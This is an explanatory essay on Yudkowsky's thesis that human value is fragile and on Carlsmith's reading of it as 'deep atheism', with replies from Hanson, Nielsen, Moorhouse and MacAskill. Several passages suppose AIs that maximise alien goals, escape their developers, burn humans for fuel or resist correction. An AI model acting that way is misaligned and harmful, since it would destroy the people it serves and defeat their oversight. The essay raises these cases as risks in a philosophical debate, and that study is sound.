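# Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, and Carlsmith's reading of it as "deep atheism"

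## Yudkowsky's argument that the future will be good only if it is steered

The fragility of value is the thesis that human values have several parts, and that the long-term future may be worth almost nothing if powerful agents pursue nearly all of those parts but leave one out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, proposed it in January 2009. In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith named the outlook behind it "deep atheism" and asked whether people who share it have any reason to trust one another.

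Yudkowsky published *Value is Fragile* on 29 January 2009 on Overcoming Bias, a blog about human reasoning where he had been writing for more than two years. Its central claim is that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are, roughly, the standards people use to criticise and revise their own morals, so the claim allows for moral change. Yudkowsky estimated that a full defence would require revisiting three quarters of his posts on the blog. He did not attempt one there, so readers have to piece the argument together from this post and the ones around it.

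### Values, scores and paperclips

Philosophers call the things people want for their own sake terminal values, and the things people want only as a means to something else instrumental values. Someone who takes a dull job to pay for music lessons values the wages instrumentally and perhaps values the music terminally.

Yudkowsky describes agents using utility functions, a tool from economics. A utility function gives every outcome a score, and the agent tries to make that score as high as possible. When the agent is unsure what an action will lead to, it multiplies the score of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. An expected utility maximiser always takes the action with the largest sum.

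His stock example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined agent whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in existence. It might master physics, run factories and bargain shrewdly with people, all for the sake of paperclips. This illustrates the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any degree of intelligence can go with almost any goal. *Complexity of Value*, an article on the ideas behind Yudkowsky's argument, adds that capable minds tend to converge on answers to questions of fact, but that what is right has no simple core they would discover in the same way.

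### Why a good future needs someone who wants it

The argument starts with the origin of human values. Under natural selection, a gene spreads only when its carriers leave more copies of it than their rivals do. People feel hunger, lust and parental love, which tended to spread their ancestors' genes, but they now follow these feelings for their own sake. For example, they use contraception, and adoptive parents love children who do not share their genes. In an earlier post, *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow*, Yudkowsky wrote that the single criterion of fitness "shattered into a thousand values". Those values exist in human brains. He argues in the post that a measure of a Bach fugue's beauty can be found only in a brain, because the sound waves don't contain one.

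A mind with a different history can therefore have different values, and Yudkowsky thinks that nothing outside the mind would correct them. He expects readers to object that a superintelligence would notice that its utility function was mistaken and rewrite it. He replies that it would need a standard by which to call the function mistaken, and a paperclip maximiser's only standard is paperclips. It would judge whether to adopt love or curiosity as a terminal value by how many paperclips the change would bring. He also doesn't expect competition to weed out minds that lack human values, because an agent can be curious as a means to its goals and stop when curiosity is no longer useful.

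From this Yudkowsky concludes that what humans value comes about only where someone who values it works to make it happen, a point he calls "no free lunch". If humans, and whatever inherits their values, lose control of events, nobody is left trying to make the world good by human standards. In the comments he compared the hope that it will turn out well anyway to that of a lottery ticket holder, who can keep thinking up new reasons to expect a win without changing the odds.

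This last step depends on the assumption, which the post more or less takes for granted, that a single agent will gain an overwhelming advantage and keep it. Without such an agent, good things might turn up as by-products or survive among agents that keep one another in check. One reader of the post agreed that relentless pursuit of a badly chosen goal would probably make for a dull universe, but pointed out that such pursuit is possible only if one agent has that kind of lasting advantage.

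### Three minds with one thing missing

To show how little has to go wrong, Yudkowsky imagines minds that have nearly all of human value. One of them lacks only boredom, so it finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time, as far out into space as it can reach.

Another mind wants the feelings that humans enjoy, but has no idea that they should be about anything. It feels as if it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. Yudkowsky compares it to the experience machine, a device the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined in 1974, whose users experience any life they like while floating in a tank. The last mind cares about real discoveries but does not value experience, so it fills the universe with achievements that nobody is conscious to enjoy. Yudkowsky admitted that he was not quite certain that this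 was possible, since consciousness still confused him.

He also limited the claim. "Not every single blow will shatter all value", he wrote, but he thought more than one possible blow would. He did not say which losses a good future could survive, but in a post on boredom from the same month he listed sympathy, boredom and consciousness as what matters most. He thought that losing any one of them would destroy most of the expected value of the future, and that aliens who had evolved only these three might make good friends. Sympathy is on the list because he does not expect it in an arbitrary maximiser. According to the summary of his view in *Rationality Reading Group*, such an agent would treat other minds as complicated systems to predict or rearrange, and would not feel what they feel.

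The thought experiments rely on intuitions that not everyone shares. Someone who believes that only pleasure is good in itself has no obvious reason to call the replayed experience or the false discoveries worthless. One of Yudkowsky's readers wrote that once we had met our duties to others, he saw nothing wrong with turning ourselves into matter arranged for maximum pleasure. On that view, value is much less fragile. There is also a separate, long-running dispute about how small an error could be fatal.

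### A thousand turns without boredom

Boredom is Yudkowsky's most developed example. It depends on a choice that any learning creature faces. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* (Geana, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a choice between exploitation (doing what you know to be rewarding) and exploration (trying new things in case they are better).

Suppose an agent has 1,000 turns. On each turn it picks an option, and a given option always gives the same number of points. An untried option is equally likely to give anything from 0 to 100. The agent tries 50 options, and the fiftieth gives 98. Trying another would give 50 points on average, 48 fewer than repeating the fiftieth. There is a 2 in 100 chance that the new option beats 98, by one point on average. That chance is worth 0.02 points on each of the 949 turns that would be left, or about 19 points in all. Since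 19 is less than 48, the agent stops looking and repeats the fiftieth option for the remaining 950 turns. It ends with about 95,600 points. An agent that tried a new option every turn would end with about 50,000.

A longer life makes the pattern more extreme. With a million turns, the agent should search until it finds an option worth about 99.9, which takes about a thousand tries, and then repeat that option for the remaining 99.9 per cent of its turns.

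This is excellent play by the agent's own score, but a human watching would see the same turn repeated 950 times. Even if that turn were a marvellous day, it would be the same day each time, with nothing new to learn. Humans may have evolved boredom because it made their ancestors explore, but they now want novelty for its own sake, even long after it has stopped being useful.

The details of boredom also matter, which helps explain the word "detailed" in Yudkowsky's thesis. According to *Seq Rerun In Praise of Boredom*, a summary of his post on the subject, humans do not want an old video game to count as new just because the shade of its pixels has changed. Aliens whose boredom worked that way could replay one level forever without feeling that anything was missing. Humans also do not tire of breathing or of living under the same laws of physics, and they should not tire of learning from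 evidence.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who also wrote for Overcoming Bias, wondered whether this was the human idea of boredom or just Yudkowsky's. He observed that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year. Yudkowsky answered that their lives look repetitive only from a distance, and asked whether they eat the same food every day or watch the same film each time they go to the cinema. That is a fair reply, but it does not show that everybody wants the same amount of novelty.

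### The cosmopolitan's objection

*Value is Fragile* opens with an opponent who finds it provincial to want human values to steer the future. The opponent asks why the galaxy should suit the prejudices of one species, and suggests that it might fill with agents quite unlike us who care greatly about their own goals, and that this might be fine.

Yudkowsky does not object to such a galaxy. Strange beings who pursue pleasures he cannot imagine, and whose life stories he could never follow, are "what the Future looks like if things go right". But he denies that this future would come about by default. When asked to picture a future without human values, the opponent pictures exotic civilisations, and so tacitly assumes minds that feel, vary and discover. Valuing variety and strangeness is itself a human trait, and only some humans have it. A paperclip maximiser does not value them and would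 leave no room for anyone who did.

Yudkowsky adds that someone who wants to move beyond present morals wants to move in a better direction, and so needs some criterion for "better". As far as anyone knows, that criterion is also in human brains. Without it, change would have no tendency to be improvement.

This argument works well against the opponent he describes, who would be dismayed by a universe of paperclips, but it would not persuade someone who would sincerely accept one. Yudkowsky does not claim otherwise, since he holds that no argument would move every possible mind.

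### What he would steer towards

Yudkowsky had spent the preceding weeks writing about where the future should be steered, in a series of posts he called Fun Theory. LessWrong's *Fun Theory*, an entry on the site that now hosts the posts, quotes his reason for writing them. Critics such as George Orwell had said that no author seemed able to describe a utopia where anyone would want to live, and Yudkowsky worried that people who cannot imagine a good future will not work for one.

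Three days before *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky summarized the series in *31 Laws of Fun*, advice for anyone who wants to invent a better world. He begins with a peasant who is delighted to hear that in Heaven nobody works and the streets are gold, and asks what an ordinary day there would be like two months later. Making a video game easier doesn't always make it better, and similarly, he argues, a good future would remove drudgery to make room for worthwhile challenges. It would also keep supplying new experiences, preferably ones that teach something. Smarter people exhaust a subject sooner, though they can also take on subjects that were beyond them before, so he thinks minds should grow at a pace that lets them absorb what they have already experienced. Each person's life should get better over time, in ways they cannot fully foresee.

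Other laws concern how much people do for themselves. Hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and played music on flutes they had whittled, whereas imagined utopias tend to give people more buttons to press and less understanding of what the buttons do. Yudkowsky wants people to grow stronger over the years and use tools they understand. He also wants to keep vastly superior minds from competing with them, because most people do not enjoy being unnecessary.

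If something must steer the whole future, people may be unable to steer their own lives. Yudkowsky discusses this problem in *Free to Optimize*, using an example about money. A very powerful AI acts to ensure that you have at least $1,000,000. It forecasts that you will earn $999,750 by yourself, so it gives you $250 and leaves. On one view, you earned 99.975 per cent of the money. On another, your work made no difference to your total, because if you had been going to idle, the AI would have predicted it and given you the full million.

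Now suppose the AI gives everyone $1,000,000 as a flat policy, and you earn your $999,750 on top, for a total of $1,999,750. The AI has helped you far more but constrained you less, because every dollar you earn adds to what you have. Yudkowsky concludes that people care how help reaches them, and that a good helper would have to respect this. He also worries that if help is too dependable, people may stop using their own strength, as can happen to children with large trust funds.

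His tentative solution comes from law. He had learned that courts follow precedent so that people can predict the consequences of their actions and plan accordingly. A benevolent power might likewise steer only by giving the world better rules, stable and simple enough to understand, and leave people to run their own lives. His account of boredom has a similar structure. The most general things, such as caring about sentient minds at all, stay fixed, as do the lowest-level ones, and people look for novelty in between.

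It is doubtful that such rules could be simple enough. One reader objected that the improvements people want, such as "no pointless agony", may be so hard to state that applying them takes intelligence, which would bring back the meddling god the rules were meant to avoid. Whoever picks the rules also still has enormous influence over what kinds of life are possible. Yudkowsky offered the idea as a lower bound that any better proposal ought to match.

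### Was the universe lucky?

Hanson had a more basic objection. He and Yudkowsky had recently argued at length over how suddenly AI might outstrip humanity (exchanges later collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). In a comment on *Value is Fragile*, he wrote that he had read all the posts and still rejected their grand conclusion. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values in the first place, or whether good values became unlikely only at the stage after ours.

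Yudkowsky referred him to *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow*, a dialogue in which one speaker marvels that a process as brutal as natural selection produced creatures capable of love. The other replies that the marvelling is circular, because people judge evolution's result by the values evolution gave them. Creatures with other values would have admired a different outcome. The speakers settle on calling the emergence of love a "moral miracle", astonishing by the standards of the morality evolution produced but unremarkable as a matter of cause and effect.

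It is therefore no surprise that our values match our values, but this does not answer Hanson's question about how often evolution produces minds we would be glad to share a universe with. Yudkowsky came closer to an answer further down the comments, where he gave some rough estimates. He thought an evolved alien species was highly likely to have something like pleasure and pain, moderately likely to have a boredom like ours, and unlikely to have a sense of humour. For a paperclip maximiser that arose from self-improving code or careless programmers, he lowered the likelihood of pleasure and pain to medium and of boredom to low. So he seems to place most of the bad luck at the later stage, as Hanson's second question suggested. The estimates also mean that his pessimism depends much more on how a mind comes about than on whether it is human.

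### How he puts it now

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's thesis is that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI "using anything remotely like current techniques", every human being will die. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the thesis in full. The book's online supplement keeps the older argument but changes its emphasis.

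In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story of the mind that lacks only a taste for novelty, but say they don't find it plausible. They argue that engineers skilled enough to give an AI every good value but one would almost surely be skilled enough to stop it from escaping before they had finished. They now use the story to show how creatures who share most of our desires could still cause a catastrophe, but they expect an AI to have much stranger wants.

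They also reply to people who hope that an AI might spare a billionth of the universe for human beings. They argue that an AI could care a little about humans in many ways, few of them pleasant. It might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the morals of the 2020s forever, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes. Even humans who love nature might remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too.

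But they reject the idea that someone must write down every human value and weigh it correctly. In principle, an AI could aim at whatever humans are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser. They think this is unachievable with present methods, and that it matters more that an AI let people correct it after they discover a mistake. This position is milder than the 2009 post might suggest on its own. Only a narrow range of goals would still lead to a good future, but giving an AI one of them does not require a complete theory of ethics.

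Yudkowsky and Soares have hardly changed their position on cosmopolitanism. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* they write that they care about minds of every kind, but that most possible minds would not care about humans in return. The page includes a parable by Soares in which an engineer is comforted that an AI's values will at least be complex. The AI burns everyone for fuel and fills the galaxies with endlessly intricate puppet shows, no two alike, that nobody watches. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a civilisation tied for ever to the values of the twenty-first century would be dystopian too. They want humanity to build superintelligence one day, but to back off for now until it understands much better what it would be making.

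## Carlsmith's first essay: distrust of nature and of intelligence

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that good things seldom happen unless somebody works for them. Joe Carlsmith has tried to explain why this seems so natural to Yudkowsky. Carlsmith has a doctorate from Oxford and works at the AI company Anthropic on the values of its model, Claude. He moved there in late 2025 after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, 2025).

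Carlsmith published *Deep atheism and AI risk* on 4 January 2024, as the second essay in his series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities roughly as broad as a person's). The series is about how people should treat beings very unlike themselves, and how hard they should try to control them. The series opens with Timothy Treadwell, who loved grizzly bears and lived among them, and whom a bear eventually ate. The film-maker Werner Herzog thought Treadwell had failed to take seriously the "overwhelming indifference of Nature". Carlsmith finds a similar mistrust of nature in Yudkowsky's writing, and calls it deep atheism.

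In a lecture at Stanford that October, Carlsmith said he had written the series less to prove a thesis than to make people notice the philosophy behind arguments about AI. He added that people who don't share that philosophy, such as religious believers, can also worry that AI might kill everyone.

### Shallow and deep atheism

Shallow atheism is disbelief in an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God. Many shallow atheists still trust something else, such as science or the good sense of the people in charge, to make things turn out well. Deep atheism is a basic distrust of both nature and intelligence itself as sources of goodness. In the lecture, Carlsmith considered adding competition to the things a deep atheist distrusts. Anyone willing to give up something good in exchange for power has an edge over rivals who aren't, so the winners won't necessarily be good.

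Carlsmith borrows the words yin and yang from Chinese thought and admits that he uses them loosely. Yin means receiving and letting go, and yang means acting and controlling. Someone who falls asleep on a night train is being yin towards the driver, which is sensible if the driver is reliable. A person who trusts hardly anything will lean towards yang. Yudkowsky's warning that the future crashes if we let go of the steering wheel is an extreme example.

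Michael Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, writes that people often tell him the name "deep atheism" is a misnomer. Someone who believes fervently in a cruel God, or in a loving God and a hostile world, would seem to be a deep atheist without being an atheist. After his wife died, the Christian writer C. S. Lewis asked in his diary whether God might be evil. Nielsen considered "cosmic pessimist" instead but saw problems with that too, and he likes that the existing name keeps the link with religion. The lecture settles part of this by putting the most weight on the denial that a perfect being underlies reality, which someone who believes in a cruel God can accept but someone who believes in a loving God cannot.

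### What Yudkowsky wrote and what Carlsmith adds

The mood of deep atheism comes from Yudkowsky. After his brother Yehuda died at nineteen, Yudkowsky wrote in an essay that he never had a moment of disbelief, because he knew what kind of universe he lived in. His religious family had to reconcile the death with a benevolent God. Yudkowsky was furious with a world where such deaths can happen and wanted to remake it, though he did not "believe the universe to be evil".

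Yudkowsky also wrote "You are not safe. Ever," along with a warning that nobody truly begins to search for the right way to think until their parents have failed them and their gods are dead. His parents were Orthodox Jews, and he has written that rejecting their religion broke his trust in the sanity of the people around him. He thinks a rationalist starts growing only after such a break.

These passages express a stance, and Carlsmith supplies most of the argument for it. He suggests the stance can come from combining shallow atheism with a refusal to think wishfully and some rules of thumb about what to believe before seeing the evidence.

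Scout mindset is the rationalist term for refusing wishful thinking and wanting to see things as they are. A scout cannot rule out a possibility just because it would be horrible. But she might look around and find that her parents are sane, her civilisation is competent and she is in little danger, so scout mindset does not by itself justify distrust. Carlsmith complains that Yudkowsky often conflates the two, and treats people who read the evidence differently as if they were avoiding the truth.

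Carlsmith also cites the writer Kaj Sotala, who points out that constant vigilance uses up resources, so the mere possibility of danger can't justify it. Checking a parent's answer isn't worthwhile either unless you expect to improve on it. Carlsmith remarks that one way to have nobody above you is to put everybody else below you. He finds Yudkowsky much more convincing about death than about the incompetence of other people and their institutions.

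A reviewer on LessWrong two years later had forgotten nearly all the essay's details but still found the label useful. The reviewer doubted, though, that argument could settle whether deep atheism is true, because people cannot write out their values and deepest expectations about reality as a chain of reasoning, and the arguments they give may not be why they hold the view. Nielsen likewise observes that parents who lose a child to cancer may come to see the universe as a much harsher place, even though they do not revise their estimate of infant mortality.

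This is a plausible psychological explanation, and it fits Yudkowsky's account of his own life. But people can still check whether an argument is sound, whatever made its author want to believe it.

### Why an arbitrary thing is probably not good

If a perfect God made everything, then whatever exists must be fundamentally good, even when nobody can see how. Without such a God, nothing guarantees that what exists is good. A given thing might still be good, but we need a reason to think so.

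Rationalists call skipping that reason "privileging the hypothesis". If a million people might have committed a murder and there are no clues, each has a one-in-a-million chance of being the killer, so a detective needs evidence before singling out Mortimer Snodgrass. Carlsmith applies this to goodness. If being good means being one particular way among many, the claim that something is good also needs evidence. For example, if only a sandcastle counts as good, you should not expect to find anything good in a box of sand after shaking it.

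You shouldn't expect anything bad either, since suffering also takes a particular arrangement of matter. In the lecture, Carlsmith asked his audience to imagine every possible arrangement of the matter in the room. A few would contain happy people and a few would contain people in pain, but the vast majority would be neutral. He called this a hazy intuition and "not at all an airtight argument".

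It is unclear what "particular" means, since "Mortimer didn't do it" is also a hypothesis and is almost certainly true. Carlsmith concedes that he may only be using "particular" to mean "unlikely", which would make the argument circular.

The result also depends on your ethics. For someone who cares only about avoiding suffering, almost any box of sand is fine, because sand doesn't suffer. Until they look at how much suffering there is, they have a rosier view of the universe than Yudkowsky, who wants sandcastles.

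Evidence can quickly overwhelm a starting guess. Carlsmith uses his own first name as an example. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one man in 200 is named Joe, and a stranger tells you his name is Joe. If men with other names say this only once in 100,000 introductions, while Joes always give their real name, the odds that he is a Joe move from 199 to 1 against to about 500 to 1 in favour. Similarly, our starting guess about nature matters very little once we have had a good look at it.

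### A good look at nature

Yudkowsky gives the examples of wasp larvae that eat living caterpillars from the inside and old elephants that starve when their last set of teeth falls out. Carlsmith thinks animal suffering is a simpler case against a good God than the suffering of children. Believers can blame much human suffering on human freedom, but that does not explain deer burning in forest fires millions of years ago. C. S. Lewis suggested that a fallen angel had corrupted the animal world before humans appeared.

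Some biologists, known as group selectionists, had expected predators to evolve restraint in breeding so as not to run out of prey. Yudkowsky ridiculed this as wishful thinking and cited an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade selectively bred groups of beetles for low numbers. According to Yudkowsky, the adults "adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae".

Carlsmith looked up the paper and could not find that result. In its table of averages, adults in the groups bred for low numbers ate eggs and larvae at lower rates than adults in the unselected control groups, and at rates comparable to those in the groups bred for high numbers. He saw nothing about female larvae in particular.

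A commenter then read the body of the paper. The table pools all the populations bred for low numbers, so it doesn't show how differently they had evolved. The populations differed significantly on five of the nine traits Wade measured. Some were more cannibalistic than the controls, while others took longer to develop or produced fewer young. Wade's explanation was that there are many ways to keep a population small. The commenter could not find support for the detail about females either, and thought Yudkowsky might have misread the table.

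Yudkowsky was right that selection for small groups can produce cannibals, but wrong to present cannibalism as the general result. Some of the beetles evolved to have fewer young, which is much the sort of restraint the group selectionists had hoped for. We should expect such mixed results from a process that keeps whatever works, whether or not it causes suffering, so they are poor evidence that nature favors cruelty.

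Nielsen, a physicist by training who calls himself an optimistic cosmist, agrees that the laws of physics do not look friendly. But he thinks that people who look at nature this way overlook how surprising it is that these laws let tiny physical systems such as human beings work out how the world behaves and then improve their part of it. We can easily imagine universes that nothing inside them could understand or control. In ours, several billion people will get enough to eat for most of their lives, learn to read and live past seventy.

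This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the universe is bound to defeat us, but a weak one to Yudkowsky. He also thinks a good future is possible if people work for it, and he would point out that people had to build the safe places Nielsen admires. Nielsen admits that the prospect of superintelligent AI is testing his optimism. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that many civilisations will discover a technology that destroys them, in which case good places can exist but may not last.

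Nielsen also doubts that deep atheism is a well-formed scientific question yet. Friendliness comes naturally to many mammals but means little to a shark, so it's unclear what it would mean for the universe to be friendly.

Another commenter thought the question itself was a mistake, because trust and distrust are feelings people have towards one another. On this view, a person who distrusts the universe still treats it as somebody, and is in that respect closer to a believer than an ordinary atheist is. A really deep atheism would stop attributing thoughts and desires to nature, then to governments, companies and AI, and finally to the processes that make up our own minds.

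Carlsmith invites this objection when he calls nature a terrible mother who eats her babies for breakfast, but the argument doesn't depend on the imagery. In the last essay of the series, he says that by trustworthy he means something like "can be counted on to end up good". We can distrust thin ice in that sense without suspecting it of malice.

### Why being clever is not enough

On Carlsmith's reading, Yudkowsky has given up not only on nature but also on the hope that sufficiently intelligent minds will find their way to goodness. This is the orthogonality thesis again. Intelligence helps an agent find means to its ends but doesn't supply the ends, so anyone who reasons their way out of a goal does it for the sake of another goal they already had. David Hume made the same point in the eighteenth century when he called reason a slave of the passions. In the lecture, Carlsmith gave the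 example of a chess program, which will never decide that it should help the meek, however good it gets at chess.

Moral realists, who think that moral truths hold independently of anyone's attitudes, may disagree. Carlsmith is mainly concerned with those who also place these truths outside the natural world. He argues that if moral truths have no effect on nature, they had no effect on how our moral intuitions evolved, and it would be a fluke if those intuitions were correct. We would have no more reason to trust our moral intuitions than a paperclip maximiser has to trust its own.

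If instead reasoning somehow puts minds in touch with moral truth, then intelligent aliens and AIs should come to agree with us about morality, as we expect them to agree with us about mathematics. An AI built to make paperclips would think hard, realise its mistake and reform itself without further training. Carlsmith regards this hope as a kind of trust, close to religious faith, with reason in the role of God.

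Carlsmith grants that few realists go so far. Many think that a clever AI would know what was good but might not care, just as people sometimes believe they should give to charity and don't. He replies that this is little comfort, because Yudkowsky also expects a clever AI to know what humans mean by "good".

The LessWrong reviewer liked this part of the essay least, and thought that Carlsmith had not chosen the strongest version of realism. The reviewer would give moral claims a status similar to mathematical ones. Any advanced reasoner would probably end up using something equivalent to the natural numbers, even though numbers do not exist in some inaccessible place outside nature, and perhaps different minds would converge on some moral principles in the same way. This avoids the fluke, because minds would find such principles by reasoning rather than receiving them from elsewhere. But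 a paperclip maximiser can use arithmetic to make paperclips, and it might treat moral principles the same way. The reviewer agrees that such convergence would not remove the danger from AI.

In *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value*, an essay written with Claude, Łukasz Stafiniak (2026) tries to close that gap by separating intelligence from rationality. A rational agent, in his sense, can examine its own objectives and recognise itself as one perspective among others. He thinks moral facts are facts about what it is to be in that position. He accepts that a powerful optimiser without these capacities could be indifferent to value. But an agent can recognise another perspective without caring about it, as a con artist does.

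It is also unclear whether Yudkowsky is an anti-realist. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, one reader called Yudkowsky a moral fictionalist, someone who treats morality as a useful story. Another called him an anti-realist, then changed their mind after rereading his post about the Pebblesorters, imaginary aliens who care only about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. The correct sizes are the prime numbers. A heap of nine is wrong even if every Pebblesorter approves of it, because nine is not prime. Yudkowsky holds that humans can likewise all be mistaken about what is right.

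That sounds like realism, except that the aliens are trying to do what is prime, rather than trying and failing to do what is right. They have no interest in "right", whose meaning depends on standards that humans happened to evolve. The second reader concluded that Yudkowsky could have used a different word for those standards, and been an anti-realist, while changing almost nothing else he wrote. If so, it matters little whether he is called a realist. Deep atheism needs only the claim that intelligent agents do not converge on the same values as they get smarter, which Carlsmith considers compatible with some kinds of moral realism.

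Carlsmith is sceptical of moral realism himself, and has drawn some criticism for this since he joined Anthropic. In *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, a Washington Free Beacon article, Aaron Sibarium (2026) called it awkward that several senior employees of a company trying to give its AI an ethical character do not believe in objective morality. He cited Carlsmith, who helped to draft Claude's constitution, as one example. In the closing essay of the series, however, Carlsmith says he is less sure of anti-realism than some deep atheists are. If moral realism is true, he wants people to be able to notice and respond.

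### What is left to trust

Carlsmith says, on Yudkowsky's behalf, that if goodness comes from neither nature nor intelligence, it comes from the human heart, by which he means the things people care about. Nature is indifferent, but it produced creatures who value love and friendship and live where they can find both. For a realist who thinks moral truths have no effect on nature, it would be an amazing piece of luck if evolution had made us value the right things. An anti-realist can reply, as Yudkowsky did in his dialogue on the origin of love, that we are judging evolution's result by the values it gave us.

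This makes the distrust less sweeping than it first sounds. Once you have values, your own intelligence is good to have, because it helps you pursue them. If you are lucky, the people around you also care about much the same things. Yudkowsky is exasperated by human stupidity, but he usually sides with humanity. In his next essay, Carlsmith asks whether deep atheism entitles Yudkowsky to do so.

### Loving a world you don't trust

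In the closing essay, *Loving a world you don't trust*, Carlsmith explains how much of this he accepts. He agrees that nobody is entitled to assume in advance that reality is good, and that death and suffering are enough to break some kinds of trust in it. He would decide what else to trust case by case, giving much less weight to priors. He also admires the deep atheist's freedom to say that bad things are just bad, whereas people who hold nature sacred often look for some meaning in disease and death. He is glad, for example, that humans got rid of smallpox, even though it was natural.

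Carlsmith differs in how he feels about a world he doesn't trust. You can love something without trusting it, as you might love a five-year-old but not let him manage your money. Carlsmith describes a range of attitudes to the universe. At one end is H. P. Lovecraft, whose horror stories depict a universe that would drive us mad if we understood it, and at the other is the astronomer Carl Sagan, who looked at the same universe with wonder. In the middle are people who feel little about it either way. Carlsmith places himself towards Sagan's end and thinks Yudkowsky is often there too. The argument about priors doesn't favour Sagan's attitude over Lovecraft's, since both men could make the same predictions.

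Carlsmith explains this kind of love using G. K. Chesterton, who compared his acceptance of the universe to patriotism. A patriot does not leave because the country is miserable, and may hate what is wrong with it all the more. Carlsmith also draws on the psychologist Erich Fromm's idea of motherly love, in which a mother sees her child's faults clearly and stays anyway. But he does not think this loyalty should be unconditional. He says that we could love the people in hell but not hell for what it is, and that we ought to destroy it.

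Carlsmith also complains that deep atheists sometimes talk as if they stood outside nature, judging it. People are part of nature, so how good it turns out to be depends partly on what they do.

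## Would a small error in values ruin the future?

People who distrust nature and intelligence as thoroughly as Yudkowsky does can still disagree about how exact the values that steer the future must be. His examples, such as the mind without boredom, support the claim that leaving out certain whole parts of human value would ruin the future. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith describes a broader lesson that readers easily take from these examples, which is that under extreme optimisation, even slightly wrong values tend to produce a worthless future.

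Yudkowsky sometimes suggests the broader claim. He once imagined an exact definition of worthwhile happiness, a thousand bytes long, and said that the value an AI created by following it would fall rapidly if you began to mutate the definition. But losing a whole part of value is a different kind of error from getting a part slightly wrong, so an argument about one may not apply to the other.

### When one missing part spoils the rest

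Suppose the worth of a future depends on three things, say consciousness, novelty and contact with reality, each scored from 0 to 1. If its worth is the product of the scores, a future with full marks is worth 1, but one with no novelty and full marks on the other two is worth 1 × 0 × 1 = 0. If its worth is the average of the scores, the future without novelty is worth two thirds.

Multiplying the scores is right only if no part is worth anything without the others. That is plausible for consciousness if you think a discovery matters only when somebody is there to enjoy it. It is less plausible for novelty, since a marvellous day repeated for ever still seems better than nothing. You could instead multiply the score for consciousness by the average of the other two. Then losing consciousness leaves 0 and losing novelty leaves one half. This mixed formula fits Yudkowsky's remark that some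 blows would shatter all value and others would not.

Even with a pure product, a single small error doesn't ruin the future. If novelty falls from 1 to 0.9 and the other parts stay at 1, the future is still worth 0.9. Small errors do serious damage only when there are many of them. With twenty parts at 0.9 each, the product is about 0.12.

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill defend a version of the idea that a future's value is the product of several factors. They think that if humanity survives but makes no serious effort to aim for the best feasible future, very few of the futures open to it would achieve most of that future's value. A rich, free and happy civilisation might still mistreat its digital minds, misunderstand what makes a life go well, or stay far smaller than it should. To show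 how much one failure can reduce a future's value, they give six scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.021.

They also consider random scores. If five independent factors are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average score for each factor is 0.5, but the average product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034, and one in a thousand scores 0.48 or more.

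These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the five scores are independent. A civilisation wise enough to get one moral question right may well get others right too. In the extreme case where all five scores are always equal, the expected product rises to one sixth, more than five times as high. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reply to the series, also points out that factors between 0 and 1 can never give a negative product, even though a future full of suffering could be worse than nothing.

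Moorhouse and MacAskill have another argument that does not depend on the product. On many moral views, twice as many resources put to good use produce twice as much value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Filling the rest might not be enough either, because the best uses of matter may be far better than almost all the others. Views that cap value can leave more room for error, but some leave even less. If a view caps good and bad things separately, the future might miss most of its possible value because one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of its resources went to something bad.

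All of this makes a nearly ideal future hard to reach, but it doesn't show that a future that falls short will contain "almost nothing of worth" in the sense Yudkowsky meant. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against picturing a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value as barren, since our own world with all the pain removed might be worth no more than that.

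People can also hit narrow targets when they try. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them.

### Why hard optimisation might magnify a small error

The broader claim needs an argument about what optimisation does to errors. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Extremal Goodhart is the version in which extreme cases break the link between a measure and what it was meant to track. Carlsmith calls extremal Goodhart the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for value fragility.

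The argument is that a slightly wrong utility function may agree with the true one in familiar situations, but a powerful optimiser searches a vastly larger space. If the two functions' scores are uncorrelated there, a top score on the wrong one is no evidence about the score on the true one, so you should expect the same true value as at a random point in that space. Yudkowsky thinks a random arrangement of matter is worthless, like the shaken box of sand, so the optimised future would be worthless too. Carlsmith says the argument is not airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the correlation fails.

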